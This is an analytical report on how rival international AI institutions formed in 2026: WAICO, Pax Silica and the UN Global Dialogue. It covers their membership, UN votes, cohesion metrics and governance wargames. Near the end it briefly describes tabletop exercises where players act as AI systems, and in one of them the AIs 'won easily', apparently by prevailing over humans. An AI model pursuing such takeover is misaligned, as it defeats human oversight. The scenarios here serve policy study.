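China chose a different legal form for WAICO, a treaty organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. China is one of the 29, though some early reports left this unclear. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) counts China in the total, and so does the full list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

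| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed by the end of July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
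| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Most of the later signatories signed on 31 July, five of them at a joint meeting with China's assistant foreign minister, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). A 38th state has since joined, but EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) gives only the new total, not the state's name.

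Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO treaty article by article. The organization deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include helping members build skills and infrastructure, matching those that need technology with those that supply it, supporting open-source development, and coordinating members' rules and technical standards. Any state may apply, and the treaty sets no criteria for membership, including on values. However, the Council, on which all members sit, must approve each application, so existing members could still keep a state out.

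The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of the membership must attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of them could pass a decision. China has no veto under this rule, but it will probably have a great deal of influence as the founder, the host and the member with by far the most advanced AI industry.

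Members owe annual dues, which the Council sets using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council may also consider what each member can afford. It can accept money from companies, individuals and other bodies, provided the money does not distort WAICO's aims. A departing member must give at least a year's notice and settle what it owes, so leaving takes longer than abandoning a declaration but costs little.

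The treaty takes effect, and WAICO legally exists, after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and EconoTimes reported four days later that China was the first founding member to ratify it. At that point, two more ratifications were still needed.

Magliveras worries about what would happen if only three states ratified. Two members would then form a quorum, and he says one vote could carry a decision. This would happen only if the other member abstained, since two-thirds of two votes means both. But he is right that such an organisation would be little more than a bilateral arrangement. Western governments have also been slow to ratify. By his account, no state had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention by August 2026, almost two years after it opened for signature.

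SESEC reports that the treaty upholds respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", and sees WAICO as an alternative to existing rules, aimed at developing countries. This would make WAICO a case of competitive regime creation, except that it has not yet made any rules that could conflict with those of the OECD or any other body. The treaty also includes a promise to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI.

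### Pax Silica

The United States built its own group around supply chains. At a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025, it signed the Pax Silica declaration with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence* notes that the declaration is non-binding and quotes the State Department's description of the partners as home to the most important companies and investors in the AI supply chain.

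The signatories agreed to cooperate on everything from mineral refining to semiconductors and software, and to protect private investment from overproduction and dumping. KBS World's *Pax Silica* describes the aim as an American-led supply chain that would counter China. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign, though both have since joined.

A second summit, in June 2026, added ten partners: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That made 24 signatories, according to Tanner and colleagues. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI, so more governments are sympathetic than have joined.

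Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission would sign the following week.

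In the State Department's text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories treat economic security as fundamental to national security. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and coordinate against economic coercion and "non-market policies and practices", a phrase American officials often use about China. They also reaffirm their cooperation in keeping sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". Because they cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies", each government still sets its own.

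The declaration also provides for working groups. The State Department has proposed five, covering pro-innovation policies, the use of AI in important sectors, supply-chain cooperation, secure supply hubs, and AI security.

Pax Silica's preamble appeals to sovereignty, security and prosperity and does not mention democracy or human rights. Two of the ten signatories, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, are monarchies that do not choose their governments through competitive national elections. Pax Silica selects members that are useful to the supply chain and trusted by Washington. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Panama controls a canal and major ports.

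China's foreign ministry responded that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines in the field or form exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published in Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper owned by China's science ministry, argues that removing China from supply chains would raise costs, slow development and deprive other countries' companies of a large market.

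The charge of exclusiveness is fair, since there is no sign that China could join, but the one about ideology is weaker because the members include Israel, Qatar, India and the United Kingdom, which share little ideology.

### Access to American chips and models

States have a strong reason to want Washington's trust. A country that wants to train or run advanced models on a large scale usually needs American chips, space in an American company's data centre, or both. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to UN figures that Tanner and colleagues cite, which leaves about 10 percent for everyone else.

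It may also need American models. In June 2026 the United States suddenly imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic. Capelouto (2026), in *Token diplomacy*, reports that this massively disrupted foreign companies and governments using them. He adds that the Trump administration wants to export American AI, but only to those it regards as trusted allies and partners.

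Access on these terms could be a very large club good, but the San Francisco Declaration does not clearly provide it. Its preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", which is much weaker than a licence or a promise of chips. Governments may join hoping that membership will help them the next time Washington imposes restrictions. The June controls also gave them a reason to look elsewhere, and Capelouto says the disruption increased interest in technological independence from the United States.

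China's offer is almost the reverse. Its companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and its officials promise training. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) describes 5,000 training places for developing countries, apparently without requiring WAICO membership. States can have these generous benefits without joining, so they are not club goods.

WAICO's members get a vote on its standards and projects, and perhaps China's goodwill. That may be reason enough to join, because they give up so little by doing so. Some clearly don't regard membership as a commitment to Chinese technology. Cameroon, one of the 29 founders, is piloting a model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Tanzania signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July, but a senior official there had already told Capelouto that "America leads the pack". He is building a national model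 that start-ups can use with either American or Chinese technology. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, has been comfortable using Chinese models.

Countries that use open-weight models still need hardware. A ministry can download a Chinese model for free but may still need American chips to run it for millions of people.

### One table at the United Nations

The UN has tried to bring everyone together through its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the WAICO ceremony. All 193 member states could attend, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Participants take on no obligations, and the Dialogue cannot bind them.

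An Independent International Scientific Panel on AI informs the Dialogue. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, who come from every UN region, although the United States voted against. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Its first report found that the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents have not kept pace. The chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This makes the panel easier for rival governments to accept, but leaves the harder decisions to the Dialogue.

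In the UN's consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group of respondents to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access) first. Most other groups put safety first. A body that governments control is therefore likely to spend much of its time on who gets AI, and China's offer to the Global South is attractive on that question.

The United States and China treated the week in Geneva very differently. The United States took part in the Dialogue at working level, and its representative stressed adoption and economic growth. China sent a large delegation to a UN technology summit held the same week. Capelouto describes Chinese officials and executives in a side room at the summit, urging ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and other countries to use open-source AI. All three countries signed the WAICO agreement the following week, which suggests that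 a UN gathering can be a good place to recruit members for a smaller group.

WAICO may also gain influence at the UN. Magliveras asks how the Dialogue could leave out an organisation with dozens of members if it had already produced detailed rules. António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He does not seem to regard it as a competitor.

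The Dialogue's future is uncertain. It has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a mandate for three years. Tanner and colleagues report that several experts at a meeting in July saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

### How closed the blocs are

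| Body | Who may join | What members get | What members owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and GPAI | States that profess democratic values, with the existing members' consent | Research, data, policy advice | OECD dues; non-binding principles |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | The G7 and the EU; others may support it | A common code for developers | Almost nothing; companies report voluntarily |
| Network of AI institutes | Governments with a public body that tests AI | Shared methods and joint tests | Staff time |
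| WAICO | Any state, with the Council's approval | Training, project matching, a vote on standards | Annual dues; a year's notice to leave |
| Pax Silica | States that Washington trusts and finds useful | Supply-chain projects, possibly better access | Cooperation in protecting technology, under their own policies |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | A hearing and scientific reports | Nothing extra |

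None of these rules bars members from joining a rival body, and Kazakhstan has joined both new bodies. It entered Pax Silica at the June summit and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Kazakhstan has minerals that American companies want and long borders with China and Russia, so it has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with all three countries.

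Kazakhstan seems to be the only country in both WAICO and Pax Silica. It appears on WAICO's list of 37 and among the 19 countries named as Pax Silica participants in the State Department's November statement and the accounts of the two summits. A random selection of 19 UN members would probably include three or four from WAICO's list, so the overlap is noticeably, but not enormously, smaller than chance would produce. Part of the difference has nothing to do with rivalry, because Pax Silica looks for countries with chip factories, ports or capital, while WAICO appeals to countries without them.

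The older Western bodies overlap more with WAICO. Kenya belongs to the network of AI institutes, and Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI, despite its values requirement for members. Brazil and Indonesia are candidates for OECD membership, and Brazil and Kenya were among the G7's guests at Évian a month before they signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Most members of the BRICS group of emerging economies also signed the agreement, but India and the United Arab Emirates stayed out of WAICO and are in Pax Silica.

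A country's wealth is a better guide to which group it joined than whether it is a democracy. Pax Silica's members are mostly rich or middle-income countries with something to offer the chip industry, and WAICO's are mostly developing countries that want technology they do not produce. Both groups include democracies and autocracies. Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia are in WAICO with Russia, Cuba and Myanmar, while the Gulf monarchies are in Pax Silica with Japan and Australia. The split looks more like the old North–South division in UN votes than a dispute over rights.

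Science and Technology Daily cites a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that many middle powers are "joining everything" rather than choosing sides. The newspaper uses this finding against Washington. The finding also suggests that Pax Silica has not forced many governments to choose.

Governments can join rival institutions partly because their commitments demand little. Pax Silica asks its members to keep sensitive technology from undue access, and WAICO encourages its members to share technology and align their standards. A state can promise both as long as nobody defines "undue". If a Pax Silica working group decided that members should keep Chinese equipment out of their data centres, or WAICO adopted a standard designed around that equipment, Kazakhstan could no longer satisfy both groups.

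There is already slight evidence of this. None of the ten states that signed the San Francisco Declaration is on WAICO's list, and Kazakhstan was not among those expected to sign next. But Chile, Greece and most of the other June entrants, which have no tie to WAICO, were not among them either, so Kazakhstan's absence may mean nothing. Its decision on whether to ratify the WAICO treaty would be better evidence.

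### Whether either body has much substance

Critics say both projects are mostly symbolic. In January 2026, Spain's Elcano Royal Institute described Pax Silica as a declaration of principles "still without an implementation mechanism", a description that Science and Technology Daily quoted ten months later. The technology analyst Kyle Chan has written that China's AI diplomacy does not "have much substance". SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether they will shape the organization's standards or simply adopt Chinese ones.

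Supporters of Pax Silica reply that it has begun to act. In July the State Department offered money for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a system that would verify where chips and minerals come from and speed them through customs. Panama's ports are to test it first. In Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, says the San Francisco Declaration turns a shared vision into practical steps and lets members protect their independence together, an idea he calls "Collaborative Sovereignty".

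WAICO's defenders emphasise its membership. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's comparison between an open, development-minded approach and an American one that relies on export controls and exclusive groups. Supporters can also point to a Chinese estimate, cited by SESEC, that the first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure looks too high, since those countries have about 3.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, but no other AI organisation aimed at developing countries comes close to that scale.

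The critics have the stronger case for now. Elcano wrote before Pax Silica had any working groups, so its remark is partly out of date. But in November most of those groups were still proposals, and even $150 million would be small in an industry that spends hundreds of billions a year. When SESEC described WAICO, it had one ratification and no rules, and was still choosing its leaders. Neither body could yet make leaving damaging enough to keep a member that wanted to go.

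That could change quickly on the American side, because Washington already controls the valuable goods. If it started granting export licences for chips and models according to membership of Pax Silica, joining would be worth far more. Staying out of WAICO would also be worth far more if Washington made that a condition. China has less to withhold, since it gives away its best-known models, but it could still tie loans, cheap computing power or access to its market to WAICO membership. Many of the 38 signatories already depend on China for at least one of these.

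## How the cohesion of AI institutions is measured

Membership lists show who has joined WAICO or Pax Silica, but members can stay long after they stop agreeing with one another. Measuring cohesion fully also requires knowing whether members accept the same text and act together. Researchers have looked for evidence in founding documents, UN votes, overlapping memberships and governments' stated priorities, but each of these covers only part of the question.

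### Coding fifteen institutions

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI institutions and documents. For each one they consulted a public source and recorded who may join. They also gave it up to five points for formalisation, one each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. To measure what it stands for, they scored its emphasis on various principles at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores into an index:

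orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Institution or document | Who may join | Orientation | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| BRICS statement | Club | +2.0 | 1 |
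| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 2 |
| GPAI | Values gate | −1.0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Values gate | −1.0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Values gate | −1.5 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Values gate | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 5 |

The four bodies that make membership conditional on values have a mean score of −1.25, and the four open to any state have a mean of about +1.1. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO was designed to combine open membership with an agenda of development and sovereignty, a combination that no existing multilateral organisation offered. They think a second pole is forming in AI governance.

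The gap between the means depends a good deal on China, which is behind two of the four open bodies. Without those two, the mean for open bodies is only +0.5. The choice of cases also matters, because Guey and colleagues picked prominent examples from each of four blocs (Western, universal, Global South and Chinese-led), and a sample selected this way is likely to show opposing camps.

The index is skewed towards positive scores because it adds three principles and subtracts two. It runs from −2 to +3, and a document that fully emphasised all five would score +1. UNESCO's score of +1 may therefore mean only that its recommendation covers nearly everything. The two things being compared are also inherently related, because a body that requires its members to respect human rights will naturally write about human rights.

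Some of the classifications are debatable, though this matters less. The study gives the network of AI safety institutes a "values" gate, but the network admits governments that have a public body for testing AI, which is closer to a test of capability. The OECD's AI principles have a "capability" gate and a score of −1.0, although the OECD reviews applicants' commitment to democracy. Swapping these two classifications would leave the mean for the values gate at −1.25.

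All the scores are the researchers' own judgments. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether other people would give the same documents the same scores, but they have published the data so that others can do so. They also scored WAICO from its announcement and compared it with negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. WAICO has since acquired a treaty with voting rules and a list of signatories, which should, on paper, raise its formalisation score from 1 to at least 3.

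The study dates from June 2026, a few weeks before WAICO's founding ceremony, and makes three predictions that can now be tested. It correctly predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. None of the 29 founding signatories belongs to the OECD or the G7. It predicted no political condition for membership, and the treaty contains none. It also predicted little overlap with GPAI. Three of the founders, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, belong to both, whereas a random selection of 29 UN members would include six or seven of GPAI's about 44 members.

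These successes are less impressive than they sound. Reports of which regions China had invited were already circulating, and Guey and colleagues say they turned those reports into predictions. They did not define how much overlap would count as "little". The result would also be the same if governments cared only about money, since rich countries have little use for free training.

Checking the list of founders is better than relying on impressions. Ten of WAICO's 29 founders are African, or 34 percent, while African states make up 28 percent of UN members. Yet Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a July meeting described WAICO as having few African participants.

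### Mapping the whole field

In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith uses a much larger dataset, covering international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024, to describe the field along four dimensions. Scale is the number of institutions, diversity is how much they differ in type, density is how much they overlap, and hierarchy is whether some have authority over others.

According to Guey and colleagues, a 2025 working paper by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. The weak division of labour suggests that a dissatisfied state can easily find another forum that does similar work. But institutions may overlap without conflicting, as when two bodies both publish advice on testing models and recommend the same tests. Guey and colleagues note that the mapping covers how institutions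 relate to one another but not what they value. Its coverage also ends before WAICO and Pax Silica existed.

Judging whether AI governance is unusually fragmented requires comparing it with other fields. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) compares it with other transnational issues.

The early survey that found a regime centred on the OECD used a simpler method. It sorted initiatives by whether states led them and whether they used existing institutions or created new ones. It then judged the OECD's influence by its ties to other bodies. The G20, which includes China and Russia, had endorsed the OECD's principles in 2019, and the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat. The survey deliberately left out the content of the initiatives, so it could not have found a conflict of norms. It detected the first signs of consolidation in 2021, whereas Guey and colleagues saw a second pole in 2026.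 A second pole may well have emerged between those dates, but part of the difference could come from the methods.

Researchers can also count the states that take no part in AI initiatives. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in seven major ones. This count measures exclusion, and it would be wrong to treat those 118 states as a bloc, because many were never invited to join.

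### Votes at the United Nations

In a recorded vote at the UN General Assembly, each government present supports a resolution, opposes it or abstains. The resolutions do not bind states, but the votes show how governments with different alliances responded to the same text. A rough measure of division is the share of all pairs of voting states in which one voted yes and the other no.

| Subject | Yes–no–abstain | States voting no | Pairs on opposite sides |
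|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 3% |
| Military AI, December 2024 | 159–2–5 | North Korea, Russia | 2% |
| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | Paraguay, United States | 3% |
| Russian draft on AI governance, November 2026 (committee) | 79–57–47 | EU members, United States, United Kingdom, Japan and others | 27% |

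Votes on autonomous weapons have stayed lopsided, but they overstate agreement because many of the states in favour support only further discussion. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports one such majority. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, which has 128 parties. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and because the convention works by consensus, any one of them could block a treaty. The parties agreed to work towards an accord by 2028, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that they left open whether it would be binding.

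The vote on the scientific panel shows that a recorded vote reveals little about the reasons behind it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate appealed to sovereignty and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. AP (2026) also quotes her refusing to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and promising to work with like-minded countries on the basis of "shared values". She gave both arguments for the same no vote, and a dataset of votes would not distinguish them.

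Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian expert on the panel, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions. The objection had little to do with AI policy, and Ukraine supported the panel itself and had joined a European Union statement welcoming it. Another 72 UN members did not vote, which may mean that they disagreed, were indifferent or had no delegate present.

The November vote was far more divided, although the draft concerned the same panel and the Global Dialogue. Russia introduced the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. According to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, the text warned against a handful of companies and states monopolising AI, called for wider access for developing countries and excluded military uses. EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports 42. The vote took place in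 the Assembly's Second Committee, and the full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

Governments gave different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Russia's deputy UN ambassador dismissed such arguments as tricks to delay important decisions.

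Members of the two new blocs, Pax Silica and WAICO, also split in the vote. Nakanune, a Russian news site citing the state agency TASS, lists India and Qatar among the supporters, although both had signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration about nine days earlier. Zambia, a founding signatory of WAICO, abstained because there was no secure funding for poorer countries to take part in the next Dialogue.

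### Estimating positions from votes

Political scientists use votes to estimate ideal points, which are numbers that place each state on a line according to what it seems to want. They do not decide in advance what the line means. In a common version of the method, a state's support for a resolution is

support = −b × position + chance

Here b measures how sharply the resolution divides states along the line, and chance covers everything else that affects the vote. A state votes yes if its support is above an upper threshold, votes no if it is below a lower one, and abstains if it is in between. A computer then searches for the positions, thresholds and values of b that make the actual votes most likely.

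As an example with made-up numbers, suppose b is 1.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and −0.5, and chance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Position | Yes | Abstain | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| 0 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| +1 | 2% | 14% | 84% |

A single vote cannot establish a state's position, because a state whose position is 0 is equally likely to vote yes or no. Several hundred votes give a much more precise estimate. Researchers track a state from year to year using resolutions reintroduced with the same wording, so a changed vote is more likely to reflect a changed position than a changed text.

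There are far too few recorded votes on AI to estimate states' ideal points from them alone. Three of the four votes in the table would barely help, because they only separate two or three states from everyone else. Researchers would therefore have to infer positions from votes on other subjects. In the same committee in November 2026, a text on sand and dust storms passed by 179 votes to three, and the United States opposed it because it mentioned meetings held in Tehran. That vote would help determine the American ideal point, but it is hardly evidence of the American position on AI.

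The method also works badly when opposite ends of the line vote together, because the formula assumes that support rises or falls steadily from one end to the other. The United States and Russia usually disagree at the UN, but both oppose binding rules for autonomous weapons, while many states between them are in favour. The best-fitting value of b for such a question may be close to zero, and the model would then treat votes based on a clear military interest as chance. Adding a second dimension could solve this but would require still more votes.

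Recorded votes also overrepresent decisions on which somebody wanted to display a disagreement. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024, according to China News Service, so there is no roll call to analyse. The vote on the panel was recorded only because the United States asked for it, and several governments said they regretted that.

### Shared membership as a network

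Network analysis treats two institutions as linked if they have members in common, or two states as linked if they belong to the same institutions. If blocs are forming, there should be many links within groups and few between them. A simple measure of overlap between two institutions divides the number of members they share by the number of states that belong to at least one of them.

The calculation is easy for three of the bodies described in the previous section. It uses the 37 states on WAICO's list, the 19 named participants in Pax Silica and the nine states among the first members of the network of AI institutes. It leaves out the European Union, which is not a state.

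| Bodies | Shared members | States in either body | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO and Pax Silica | Kazakhstan | 55 | 2% |
| WAICO and the AI institutes | Kenya | 45 | 2% |
| Pax Silica and the AI institutes | Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 22 | 27% |

This measure shows two clusters, linked only by Kazakhstan and Kenya. Some of the difference comes from the sizes of the bodies. Even if all nine states in the network of institutes had joined WAICO, the overlap would be only 24 percent, because WAICO is so much larger. Dividing by the smaller body's membership instead gives 5, 11 and 67 percent, which is still a wide gap.

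The result depends heavily on what counts as a link between countries. If a shared signature counts, the New Delhi declaration connects the United States, China, Russia and India with more than 80 other countries, and the clusters almost disappear. Researchers could give deeper agreements more weight, but their judgment of depth would then largely determine the result.

Membership also changes slowly. If a government stopped sending experts to GPAI but did not withdraw, its membership links would stay the same. Records of joint tests, attendance and payments would be better evidence of whether members act together, but governments publish much less about these than about signing ceremonies.

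### What governments rank first

The UN's consultation before the Global Dialogue is the nearest thing to a direct measure of salience. Only governments put capacity-building first. According to Tanner and colleagues, the consultation drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

If most governments care more about access than about safety, a coalition that offers only safety rules leaves out what they want most. China's UN delegate appealed to this interest in access by asking the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

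But a ranking for governments as a group may hide the divisions that a study of blocs needs to find. If 70 poorer countries put capacity-building first and 40 richer ones put safety first, the summary would show capacity-building as the group's top priority and omit the disagreement. The respondents also chose whether to take part, and a government gives up nothing by listing a priority in a submission. It would be more informative to ask governments how much access to chips they would give up for a stricter safety rule, or the reverse.

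### The same words with different meanings

Coding documents and counting signatures both measure agreement on wording, but governments often use the same words to mean different things. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, examined 84 sets of guidelines. According to Guey and colleagues' summary, apparent agreement on a few principles hid wide disagreement about what the principles meant and how to apply them.

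The Russian draft of November 2026, for example, called for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to Kommersant. Belarus and North Korea co-sponsored it, and the European Union's members voted against it. A researcher who scored the text for its emphasis on rights might give it the highest score, and one who treated a yes vote as support for rights would rate North Korea as more supportive of rights than Ireland.

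Scoring each principle at 0, 0.5 or 1 cannot solve this problem, because the score measures how prominent a principle is, not what it requires. It would help to code specific practices instead, such as whether a text permits the police to use facial recognition in public, who may inspect a system and what happens to a government that refuses. Few international AI texts are detailed enough for that, because vague wording makes it possible for governments to sign them.

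### Observing a coalition before and after a dispute

To test directly whether values split AI coalitions, researchers would need to follow one group of states over time. They would record how the states cooperated on safety before a dispute over values became prominent, and then which states kept cooperating, which stayed but stopped cooperating, and which left. They would also need a similar group without such a dispute for comparison, since coalitions break up for other reasons too.

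None of the existing measures follows a disagreement within an AI institution over time to see whether it leads to a split. Guey and colleagues scored each body only once, so they can show that bodies with different rules have different priorities, but not that a disagreement over priorities produced the separate bodies. Geith's data cover ten years but track the population of institutions, not disagreements within them. The consultation happened only once, so it can't show change over time. Membership networks could show a departure, but no AI coalition has yet had a well-documented one.

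The two UN votes of 2026 come closest to measuring cohesion. AP reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the scientific panel in February, when only Paraguay sided with the United States. In November, the European Union and Japan voted with the United States against Russia's draft about the same panel. Judged by these votes, Western cohesion seemed very low in February and high in November. European values probably didn't change that much in nine months. The text and its sponsor had changed, and the European objections were largely about procedure.

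Successive drafts of one agreement would be better evidence of cohesion, especially with a record of which government requested each change. A researcher could then see whether support for the safety provisions fell when negotiators added a clause on surveillance or sovereignty, and whether support recovered when they removed it. Summit hosts have such records but rarely publish them.

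## What games and simulations show about AI agreements under strain

The organisers of a game can record every draft and refusal and, unlike summit hosts, can rerun the same negotiation with one thing changed. The most direct test of how AI blocs form would be to introduce a dispute over national values into a simulated multinational AI agreement and record whether the agreement splits. No one seems to have published such a test, though someone may have run one privately.

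The nearest thing to a test of AI agreements under strain is a method that Auracelle AI Governance Labs developed with Bath Spa University. ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), an announcement from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a simulated negotiation among people from governments, companies, universities, armed forces and civil society. The simulation is meant to show whether a policy or treaty clause holds under hostile pressure and "coalition fracture". The organisers seem to impose the fracture themselves, so the method would show whether a clause survives a split, not whether it causes one. The announcement gives no results.

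### Wargames with human players

Intelligence Rising is a wargame in which teams play governments and technology companies that are developing advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version in which players choose research projects with uncertain results, and each new capability gives them more options. Players often had to cooperate on safety and accept some limits on destabilising uses of AI for everyone to reach a good outcome. Some players went beyond the research rules and founded new organisations mid-game, so a rival body could appear without the organisers planning it.

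*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on what facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Blocs tended to follow national lines. Players made few agreements and often broke the ones they made. An opposing state might resort to a physical attack if it cared more about safety than the leading country's companies did. Players also clashed over whose values powerful AI would lock in, but this conflict arose during play, and the organisers had no matching set of games without it.

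The facilitators reported their impressions rather than results from a controlled experiment. The game also encourages racing by offering enormous returns from advanced AI, so its rules partly explain why agreements were scarce. The paper concludes that the best outcomes depend on trust built over years and on treaties with robust verification. Players who meet for a single game cannot build that kind of trust, so they are probably worse at cooperating than real diplomats.

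RAND, an American research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations of disruption by advanced AI through its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. The center's published reports are mostly about what the United States should do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants play senior members of the US National Security Council. A second *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Neither report is about a coalition of states, so they can't show what breaks one up.

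The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, runs tabletop exercises that include an international agreement. Players represent governments, AI companies, safety researchers and the AI systems themselves. The public evidence from these exercises consists of players' anecdotes. One participant has described two games with opposite assumptions about who wanted a pause in AI development. In one, an unusually capable and worried American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the capable and worried government was China's, but it failed to get a pause and the AIs won easily.

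The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. If talks failed, the United States could still expect to win the race, so China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. When China made the proposal, it had little to offer the United States, which was already ahead. Even China's economic partners, such as Brazil, would not support the proposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States. Some governments reportedly hesitated at the A Coruña summit for a similar reason.

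The second game started only about nine months before superintelligence arrived, and one person involved thought China could have bargained more aggressively. Because each kind of game was played only once, the result may also have depended on who was playing.

### An agreement that weakens as computing power grows

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses mathematics instead of players to study how long a pause could last. Its example is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

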